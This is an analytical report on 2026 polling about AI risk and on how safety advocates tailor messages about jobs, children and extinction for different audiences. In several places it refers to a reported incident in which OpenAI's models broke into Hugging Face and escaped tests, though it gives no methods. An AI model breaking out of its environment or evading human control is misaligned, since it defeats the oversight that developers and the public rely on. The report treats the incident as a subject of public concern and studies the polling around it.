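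The second survey ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so neither survey can show how the break-ins or the September warnings affected opinion. The surveys do show that opposition to data centres was already growing quickly, while general expectations of AI stayed flat. Quinnipiac's polls suggest that this pattern continued. In March, 65% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community, and EconoTimes reports that the figure was 72% in September. If the question was the same, that rise is larger than sampling noise.

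Opposition to a data centre is weak evidence of whether someone fears frontier models. In a March poll, Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list did not include the danger of the AI that the data centre might be used to build.

The longest comparison of worry about extinction comes from the polling company YouGov. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives, the share was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026. The rise among liberals is much too large to dismiss as noise in a survey of normal size. But it happened over three years, so it can't be attributed to one month of news.

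YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about the technology. The rise in worry may have begun well before those warnings, so the result is weak evidence that they caused it. The result does give good reason to doubt that growing worry is only an American reaction to American politics.

Some useful polls have no earlier reading for comparison. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast. The interviews took place between 24 and 28 September, but the poll does not establish whether that month's warnings raised the figure, which might have been just as high in August. The result will be more useful as a baseline if AP-NORC asks the question again after another incident.

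### Why 27% and 73% can both be right

In late May and early June 2026, the American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The first poll asked about likelihood and the second about concern, so a headline comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that fear of extinction had nearly tripled over the summer.

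However, The Argument asked people how probable extinction is, while Quinnipiac asked how they feel about a possibility. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should answer "not likely" to the first question and might well answer "very concerned" to the second, just as people can worry about a house fire without expecting one. Evan Hubinger, whose estimate was more than 10%, could give both answers without contradicting himself.

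Quinnipiac's question is also easier to agree with, because it asks whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and the total includes people who are only somewhat concerned. The share who were very concerned was 38%, which is much closer to The Argument's figure. Quinnipiac also surveyed all adults, while The Argument surveyed only registered voters. Some of the gap could be a real change in opinion over the summer, but because the questions differed, nobody can tell how much.

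Other polls from 2026 show how far the level of worry depends on what the pollster asks.

| What people said | Share | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI, in general | 80% | March | Quinnipiac University |
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | September | Quinnipiac University |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | September | AP-NORC |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% | September | Quinnipiac University |
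| More concerned about autonomous AI agents than about people misusing AI | 33% | September | Quinnipiac University |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% | May and June | Jain |

The first two rows of the table come from different survey questions, so the seven-point fall in concern between them doesn't show that the September warnings calmed the public. The second and last rows also come from different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that the public panicked.

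The 33% comes from a Quinnipiac question that made people choose which worried them more. 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. People who feared both had to pick one, so more than a third may have worried about autonomous agents. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published four days after the newscasts, most Americans did worry that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Still, the Quinnipiac result is bad news for anyone warning about loss of control, because more people saw human misuse as the main danger even after weeks of news about models breaking out of tests.

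Both polls also found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it, which was the CBS News poll's main finding. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A poll that offered only "stop" and "carry on" would have left the largest group without an option that matched their view.

### Who worries

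In 2023 conservatives were, if anything, slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. By 2026 liberals were more worried by 17 points, while conservatives' level of worry had hardly changed. The content of partisan news does not easily explain this. Right-wing outlets discussed existential risks slightly more often than left-wing ones between 2022 and late 2024, so at least in those years, liberals did not grow more worried simply because left-wing outlets covered the subject more.

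Politicians may account for more of it, as they seem to for climate change. President Trump's dismissal of the warnings gives his supporters a reason to play down the danger and his opponents a reason to take it more seriously. YouGov's figures are compatible with this explanation but can't be used to test it, because the change could have come at any time in the three years.

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry at all. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Including people who were somewhat concerned raises the figures to 89% and 78% and narrows the gap from 21 points to 11.

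In AP-NORC's September survey, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. The margins of error were 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans (AP-NORC, 2026), which gives a margin of about 6.4 points for the difference between them, so the 22-point gap is larger than sampling error would explain. But even among Republicans, a majority of those surveyed thought AI was developing too fast, two weeks after a Republican president had publicly rejected calls for a slowdown.

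About eight in ten survey respondents said the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The share was similar in both parties. Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm, while Republicans gave more to economic growth and competition with China. A warning about loss of control therefore addresses a concern that the parties share more evenly than data centres' emissions or a race with China.

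Opposition to local data centres is growing in both parties. Between Annenberg's spring and July surveys, it rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

People who use AI heavily are less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This fits the idea that AI frightens people less than nuclear reactors do because it is more familiar, though people who dislike AI may also avoid using it. People who say they know more about AI, however, seem to be more concerned. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so the gap may partly reflect how much alarming news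 they had read.

### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

The fourth claim within "dilution" is that people accept the warning but still give AI a low priority. The Argument's poll tests this directly because it asked the same voters about their concerns and their priorities. Only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two.

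In the published figures, 27% of people thought extinction from AI was likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought it likely. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen ranked AI that high. Rounding makes both ratios approximate, but thinking extinction likely seems to have made little difference to people's priorities.

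The poll's headline, that these voters "don't care", goes further than the evidence. The question allowed only two answers, so voters who can't afford rent and medicine would name those and leave out whatever they ranked third. Some people may also call extinction "likely" in a survey without believing it the way they believe a bill is due. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Quinnipiac's March results on jobs support that explanation, since 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own job.

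Another possible reason is that voters don't know what to do about the risk. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voting would not obviously help him. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have little reason to choose between them on that issue, even if AI frightens them.

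By the midterm elections of 3 November, several pollsters had asked which issues mattered to voters.

| Poll, 2026 | What it asked | AI item | Highest-ranked issue on the same question | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May to 3 June | Pick two top issues | AI: 6% | Not reported | Jain |
| AP-NORC, 8 to 12 October | Among the most important issues for their vote | AI: 35% | Economy: 85% | EconoTimes |
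| Gallup, 1 to 19 October | Extremely important to their vote | Building data centres: 30% | Economy and health care: 50% each | EconoTimes and 每经网 |

The 6% for AI in June and the 35% in October are not comparable, because The Argument let people choose only two issues, while AP-NORC let them call many issues important. In AP-NORC's poll, AI was well behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). People who called AI important may have been thinking about jobs, chatbots or electricity bills rather than frontier models.

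*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and Iran ranked highest among the 11 issues on Gallup's list. *最新民调：美国选民对中期选举关注度创历史新高* (2026), from the Chinese news site 每经网, gives 50% each for the economy and health care and 47% for Iran. The construction of data centres, at 30%, could rank no higher than fourth. That figure measures attitudes to one part of the AI industry rather than to the danger of its products.

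Voters gave data centres more weight in another poll, taken in the last days before the vote. Lange (2026), in *Factbox-Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections*, reports that 42% of registered voters told Reuters/Ipsos that limiting data centre construction was a very important issue or the most important one. Slightly fewer, 38%, said the same about keeping transgender girls and women out of women's sports, which American politicians have discussed for years. But when asked for the top issue in deciding how to vote, 48% of respondents named the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration. That leaves about 13% for all other subjects combined, including AI.

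The contrast between 42% and that small remainder shows that many voters will call an issue very important when a pollster asks about it alone, but put prices first when they have to choose. Fuel prices had surged since the war with Iran began in February. In *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, Sanders and Catalini (2026) reported for the Associated Press that about eight in ten registered voters wanted lower living costs to be one of the next Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same about ending the war.

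YouGov regularly asks Americans to name their most important issue, so its series shows change better than any single pre-election poll. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) covers interviews from 2 to 5 October, less than three weeks after the newscasts. Inflation had ranked first for four years, and its share had now reached a record. The September warnings clearly did not displace inflation as the top issue, but AI's share could still have risen by a point or two if another issue's share fell.

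AI could still become a major political issue despite its low salience in November. Jain compares it with abortion. He says polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. The comparison fits an AI disaster better than another warning like Coxon's post, because the ruling changed the law women lived under and not just what people had heard. Jain also says that anyone who claims to know the political effects of AI "is lying".

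### What before-and-after polls cannot prove

Even a perfectly repeated question can't separate the effect of the September warnings from the effects of everything else Americans lived through between March and September 2026, including a war, rising fuel prices, new data centres and an election campaign. If Quinnipiac's figure had risen to 65%, advocates would have credited Coxon, but a wave of job losses could have caused the same rise. The flat figure is also hard to interpret, because the warnings may have raised fear of AI while useful new products lowered it.

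The poll's timing is another difficulty, because Quinnipiac interviewed people from 24 to 27 September, ten days or more after the newscasts. In the experiment by King and colleagues, the effect of news articles on public discussion had disappeared by about the sixth day. Worry could similarly have jumped on 14 September and returned to normal before the interviews began. A poll on 15 September might have detected the jump, but it could not have shown whether the worry lasted.

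A stable average can also hide people who moved in opposite directions. In Annenberg's surveys, the overall result on AI's expected impact barely changed over four months, but many people changed their answers, and the correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.64. Some of this change came from careless answers or vague opinions. But the national average could also have stayed much the same if the September warnings had alarmed Democrats and led Republicans to dismiss the danger.

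These polls also do not show who heard the warnings. Most Americans did not watch the three newscasts, so if they heard about Coxon at all, it was through a phone or a friend. Asking respondents whether they had heard the warnings would help only a little, because people who follow AI news probably already had stronger views about AI.

A better study would interview the same people shortly before an incident, soon after it, and again several months later. It would ask them about extinction and also have them rank issues. Because incidents are unpredictable, pollsters can keep a panel ready. A weekly survey would also help, because a sudden shift in otherwise steady results is harder to attribute to slow changes such as rising prices. Experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages can separate the effect of a warning from that of other news, but they can't reproduce three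 weeks of national coverage.

Annenberg already has much of the data the first design needs. It surveyed more than 1,200 people twice in 2026, the second time just before the break-ins became public. If it asks them the same questions again, it can measure how much each person's answers have changed since July. However, a question about AI's impact over ten years is an imperfect measure of whether people fear for human survival.

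## How advocates fit their messages to different audiences

Many American voters accept warnings about AI, but few rank it among their top issues, as Jain's poll showed. Some advocates conclude that they should talk less about extinction and more about jobs and children. Others think the extinction argument can succeed if the right person makes it or a real incident supports it, and some object to any softening of the message. Each side can cite results from message tests, which are survey experiments that compare responses to different versions of an argument.

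### The case for starting with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for talking about concrete harms instead of extinction. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, but argue that saying so has not produced a popular movement. After almost three years of open letters and summits, few people were searching Google for "AI extinction". But in August 2025, news about suicides linked to chatbots set off a surge of searches, including for "AI regulation".

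Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so do not see how fast AI might improve, and they engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. All three reasons come from research on other subjects, and the team acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

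In October 2025, advocates tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. The advocates wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

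Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently than those on any other theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest. The paper's summary ranks it last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

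The method, called maximum difference scaling, measures only how messages compare with each other. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. A message that 1,000 people see, 300 choose as best and 200 choose as worst scores +0.1. Every question produces one best and one worst, so the scores average out to about zero. Some messages would still score above zero and others below it if all 18 had moved people deeply, or if none had. The test is therefore good evidence that messages about jobs do better than messages about extinction when people compare them, but it cannot show that the extinction messages had no effect.

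Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. Removing one message about a chatbot therapist raised the mental health theme's average to zero. Better messages about extinction might have raised that theme's average too.

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend whom to approach first. They used a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, and software sorted them into 20 groups with similar answers. Two groups looked especially promising because their members worry about AI and often take part in politics:

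- "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, are educated and use AI heavily. Most have mid-level office jobs, and they are twice as likely as the average respondent to think that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.
- "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are older, better off and socially progressive. They worry more about society than about their own jobs, and 60% think there is too little regulation of AI.

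The message test does not show that jobs and children are the best themes for these two groups. It took place four months later, in one of the five countries, and its results are broken down by characteristics such as age and vote rather than by group. World Guardians might respond to a more catastrophic message, since 57% of them worry about AI making decisions in war.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which ran the five-country survey and exists to raise public awareness of AI risks. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Their employers could benefit from the kind of campaign the paper recommends. However, the authors share the fear of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to come last.

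A bigger problem is that the test did not require anyone to take action. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments in 2006 and found that a medium-to-large change in people's intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in their behaviour. In focus groups by Trippenbach and colleagues, participants cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw them as a reason for political action because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Signatures, donations or letters to representatives would be better evidence, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that future studies use donations and membership figures.

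### Tests in which catastrophic arguments do well

Messages about loss of control drew far more support in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Of those voters, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84% that losing control is a serious risk that Congress should address, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Democrats and Republicans were within five points of each other on each statement.

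These figures probably make the message look more popular than it is. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and an off switch seems to have no downside. The institute is also an advocate, describing its work in *New Polling* (2026) as educating people about the "urgent need" for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence. The survey's forced-choice questions are stronger evidence because they offered a rival policy. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and the description of the standards mentioned AI that evades human control.

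Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans for *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and asked when AI companies should face major fines. Seventy per cent supported fines if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% did if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. By Trippenbach and colleagues' reasoning, support should have been much higher in the teenager's case. But approving of a fine takes less motivation than writing to a senator, so the two results do not directly conflict.

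A real incident may matter more than the choice of theme. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to scripts. In the first script, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

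Between the rounds, more details emerged about how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the break-in, and conservatives stopped treating talk of catastrophe as fearmongering. Most participants had not heard of the incident, although it had been public for weeks, and many were horrified.

This is a promising result from weak data. Engagious gives no scores or group sizes, and did not randomly assign people to scripts. The second script also differed in other ways, any of which might have helped. It included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people "dumber", which AI users did not believe about themselves, with one that AI is dehumanising.

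Reading about catastrophe can also change opinions within an hour. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether people see AI differently when a text describes it in human terms, and found little or no effect. To check that reading could shift views at all, the researchers also gave 97 people excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI, and these shifted views substantially. The researchers surveyed people immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted. They also excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test, while in ordinary life many people would skim the articles or never open them.

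The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, states the extinction argument bluntly in its title. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a discussion of the book at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. People who choose to attend such an event are a poor guide to the public, but the newcomers among them did not recoil from talk of death in the way Trippenbach and colleagues' theory would predict.

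These tests and the one by Trippenbach and colleagues measured different things. A message about extinction can change people's beliefs even if they find a message about jobs more compelling.

### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Another objection to talking about extinction is that it takes attention from people AI already harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 to plan their response to evidence that smoking was dangerous. The cigarette makers raised doubts by asking for more research, whereas Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies flood public debate with possible future risks.

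Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks makes people less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

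Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

| Effect of reading about existential risk | First result | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
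| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The significance labels account for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, since some would look significant by chance. Only the −0.42 fits the distraction theory, and it did not reappear when they repeated the measurement with more people. The extinction stories made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, with no consistent sign that they reduced other worries. In the third experiment, every group still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

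*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a response from a writer who takes extinction seriously, treats the finding as a refutation of the distraction claim. The finding does refute the claim that individuals become distracted, at least for people who have just read a few headlines, but Kayser-Bril's charge is about companies, legislatures and newsrooms. A committee can spend its only AI hearing of the year on superintelligence even if every member is just as worried about bias as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise says that effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still open questions. Rating scales may also miss some distraction among individuals, because they measure how concerned people are and not how readily an issue comes to mind.

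### Different words for different audiences

Much of the advice for reaching conservatives is to avoid the word "regulation". In Engagious' groups, conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures, such as a kill switch or a duty to report incidents. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Liberals accepted the same measures, but some doubted that anyone would enforce them.

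Religious language does well too. Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by five public figures without naming them.

| Whose words | What the statement argued | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
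| David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser | America must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The pope's statement is easier to accept than the others because few people oppose moral discernment and it asks for no particular law. The test also hid the speakers' names, so it measured only how people responded to the words. Catholics might have agreed more with the pope's statement if they had known it was his, and Democrats might have agreed less with Hawley's.

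Advice to progressives links AI to the cost of living. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, urges candidates to present AI as one more way the rich rig the economy. The firm tested more than 1,000 short videos between January 2025 and March 2026 and found that populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Its sample script warns of mass unemployment, accuses opponents of working "for the bots", and promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing at the expense of companies and billionaires who profit from AI.

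*Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (Blue Rose Research, 2026), made for the climate coalition America Is All In, connects the same distrust of elites to data centres. Unions are in a more awkward position than climate groups because some of their members build data centres. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, as saying that "Data centers will be built". A union that accepts construction can still demand safety rules, which voters in both states preferred to winning the AI race, but it can't easily join a campaign to stop construction.

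Advocates usually begin with chatbots when they address parents. In the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, 52% of parents worried that their child would befriend an AI and 69% that their child would fall in love with one. About 80% of Toscano and Stone's respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children. Warnings about extinction can also make parents fear for their children. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, reported for CNN on parents who read the September warnings and wondered whether AI could end humanity before their children grew up. Trippenbach and colleagues tested children and existential risk as separate themes, so their results cannot show how effective a message combining the two would be.

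Arguments aimed at national security officials stress hostile states, cyberattacks and weapons. Engagious' policy package assigns AI testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and adds tighter export controls on chips. Such language suits officials better than voters. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of Republicans supported national-security testing of the most capable models, but 72% supported mandatory safety testing before release. Among Democrats, the figures were 56% and 72%. The questions differed in other ways, but the "national security" label does not seem to have been more persuasive, even among Republicans.

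That result also casts doubt on some advice for people who brief legislators. Safe to Say, an anonymous website that offers talking points about AI, advises against the term "AI safety" because it is becoming partisan. It recommends comparing AI with ordinary trades that follow standards, such as electrical work, and giving congressional staff poll results for each party separately, since staff want to know whether their boss can repeat a line without facing a challenger in the next primary. The last suggestion is sensible, but the site relies partly on simulated audiences, which are no substitute for asking real staff.

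### What the industry tells the same people

AI companies and investors address many of the same worries. They tell conservatives that rules would let China win, workers that AI will make everyone richer, and parents that it will tutor their children. Sacks's and Andreessen's statements are typical of the first two arguments, and not much more than a third of voters agreed with either. Voters were most divided over Andreessen's, with 32% in favour and 31% against. Altman's did better, with 18% against, probably because most people like scientific progress and fewer see AI as a moral duty.

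Engagious also tested an optimistic script. Participants did not believe its claims about health, food and economic growth, and rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor". But both scripts came from the same project, which aimed to find a winning case for safety rules, and an advertising agency working for an AI company might have written a better optimistic script. Blue Rose Research found similar distrust of government and technology leaders. 26% of respondents trusted these leaders' assurance that AI would not cause widespread job losses, and 67% distrusted it.

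Weak arguments for AI matter less if political committees can win elections without them. According to Safe to Say, which is not a neutral site, neither of the two largest committees funded by the AI industry had run an advertisement that mentioned AI. The tactic would make sense because a committee can defeat a supporter of AI rules by attacking that candidate on crime or taxes, without voters learning why it is spending money. Techyes (2026) names Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who cosponsored a bill on safety and transparency for large AI developers, as one candidate whose race drew money from both sides. Leading the Future, which AI industry investors and executives fund, had more to spend than its rival, Public First Action. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, was counting on public opinion to make up the difference.

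Other defenders of the industry attack the advocates' evidence. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, accuses Blue Rose Research of asking leading questions. One question made people choose between helping workers who lose their jobs and letting technology companies profit while they eliminate jobs. The criticism is fair, because most voters would probably like both good jobs and successful companies. ITIF is also right to criticise the sample script's claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, for which Blue Rose Research gives no source.

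### Whether to soften the warning

Trippenbach and colleagues see everyday harms as a way to win rules on catastrophic ones. They argue that politicians will not defy a rich industry over an issue that voters rank near the bottom, so advocates must first raise its rank by talking about subjects people already care about. Anger about chatbots and suicide could then lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against a dangerous frontier model. They compare this with the way separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that the strategy could fail, since legislators might set age limits for chatbots and do nothing more.

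Advocates may gain little by proving that AI could cause extinction, since many people already accept this and others object to how highly the risk is ranked. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked 1,087 adults to say aloud how they felt about AI, without giving them a list of answers. Their most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. Earlier research described in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 59% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Those who disagreed most often objected that other problems were more important.

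Soares and Yudkowsky want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and arguments about jobs or chatbots don't support one. Soares argued in a 2025 essay that people who fear AI should state their beliefs plainly, even in policy circles, because listeners notice embarrassment and take it as a sign that the fear is unreasonable. On this view, an advocate who talks only about lost jobs will at best win policies that address unemployment.

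The plan in Blue Rose Research's script would guarantee people work, health care and housing, but a government could carry out all of it while companies built superintelligence without a single safety test. Local bans on data centres have a similar weakness, because a company can build elsewhere. But not all voters who support such bans are committed to them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% preferred a local ban to a data centre with no special rules for its AI, but only 38% preferred a ban to a data centre with safeguards, including protection against extreme risks. So concern about a concrete harm can turn into support for rules on dangerous models, if someone offers those rules. However, the safeguards also included job protections such as retraining, which may explain part of the 19-point drop.

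The same survey is discouraging for advocates of a ban. Voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%, although they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Advocates of a ban could answer that voters chose standards because nobody had convinced them that standards would fail, and that only the extinction argument can convince them. The survey predates the July break-ins and the September warnings, so it doesn't rule that out. But Engagious' participants supported specific safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that advocates who would settle for testing and incident reports don't need to persuade people about extinction first.

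There is less evidence on credibility. Softening a message could backfire if audiences discover that a campaigner who talks about homework and chatbots privately expects human extinction, but no one appears to have tested how people react to learning this. Blunt warnings can backfire too. Conservatives in Engagious' first round dismissed talk of catastrophe as fearmongering. Concrete claims also carry a risk, because voters will be able to see whether a forecast that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years was wrong.

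Advocates can partly avoid this choice by making both arguments. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* connects common worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance to the fear that people will gradually lose control to AI. Engagious recommends starting with current harms, then discussing the Hugging Face break-in, then possible catastrophes, and then specific rules. This order hides nothing, and each step makes the next more believable. But Engagious did not compare it with a script that opened with catastrophe, so the order is still a guess.

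The need for salience also depends on the audience. A campaign for millions of votes has to compete for attention with concerns like food prices, but someone briefing a legislator has half an hour to persuade one person. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has used such meetings to talk to members of Parliament directly about extinction. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. They may have been the members most open to the idea, and signing a statement is easier than passing a law. Still, the group won their support without softening its warning, and publicly backing the call is a firmer commitment than picking a message in an online survey.
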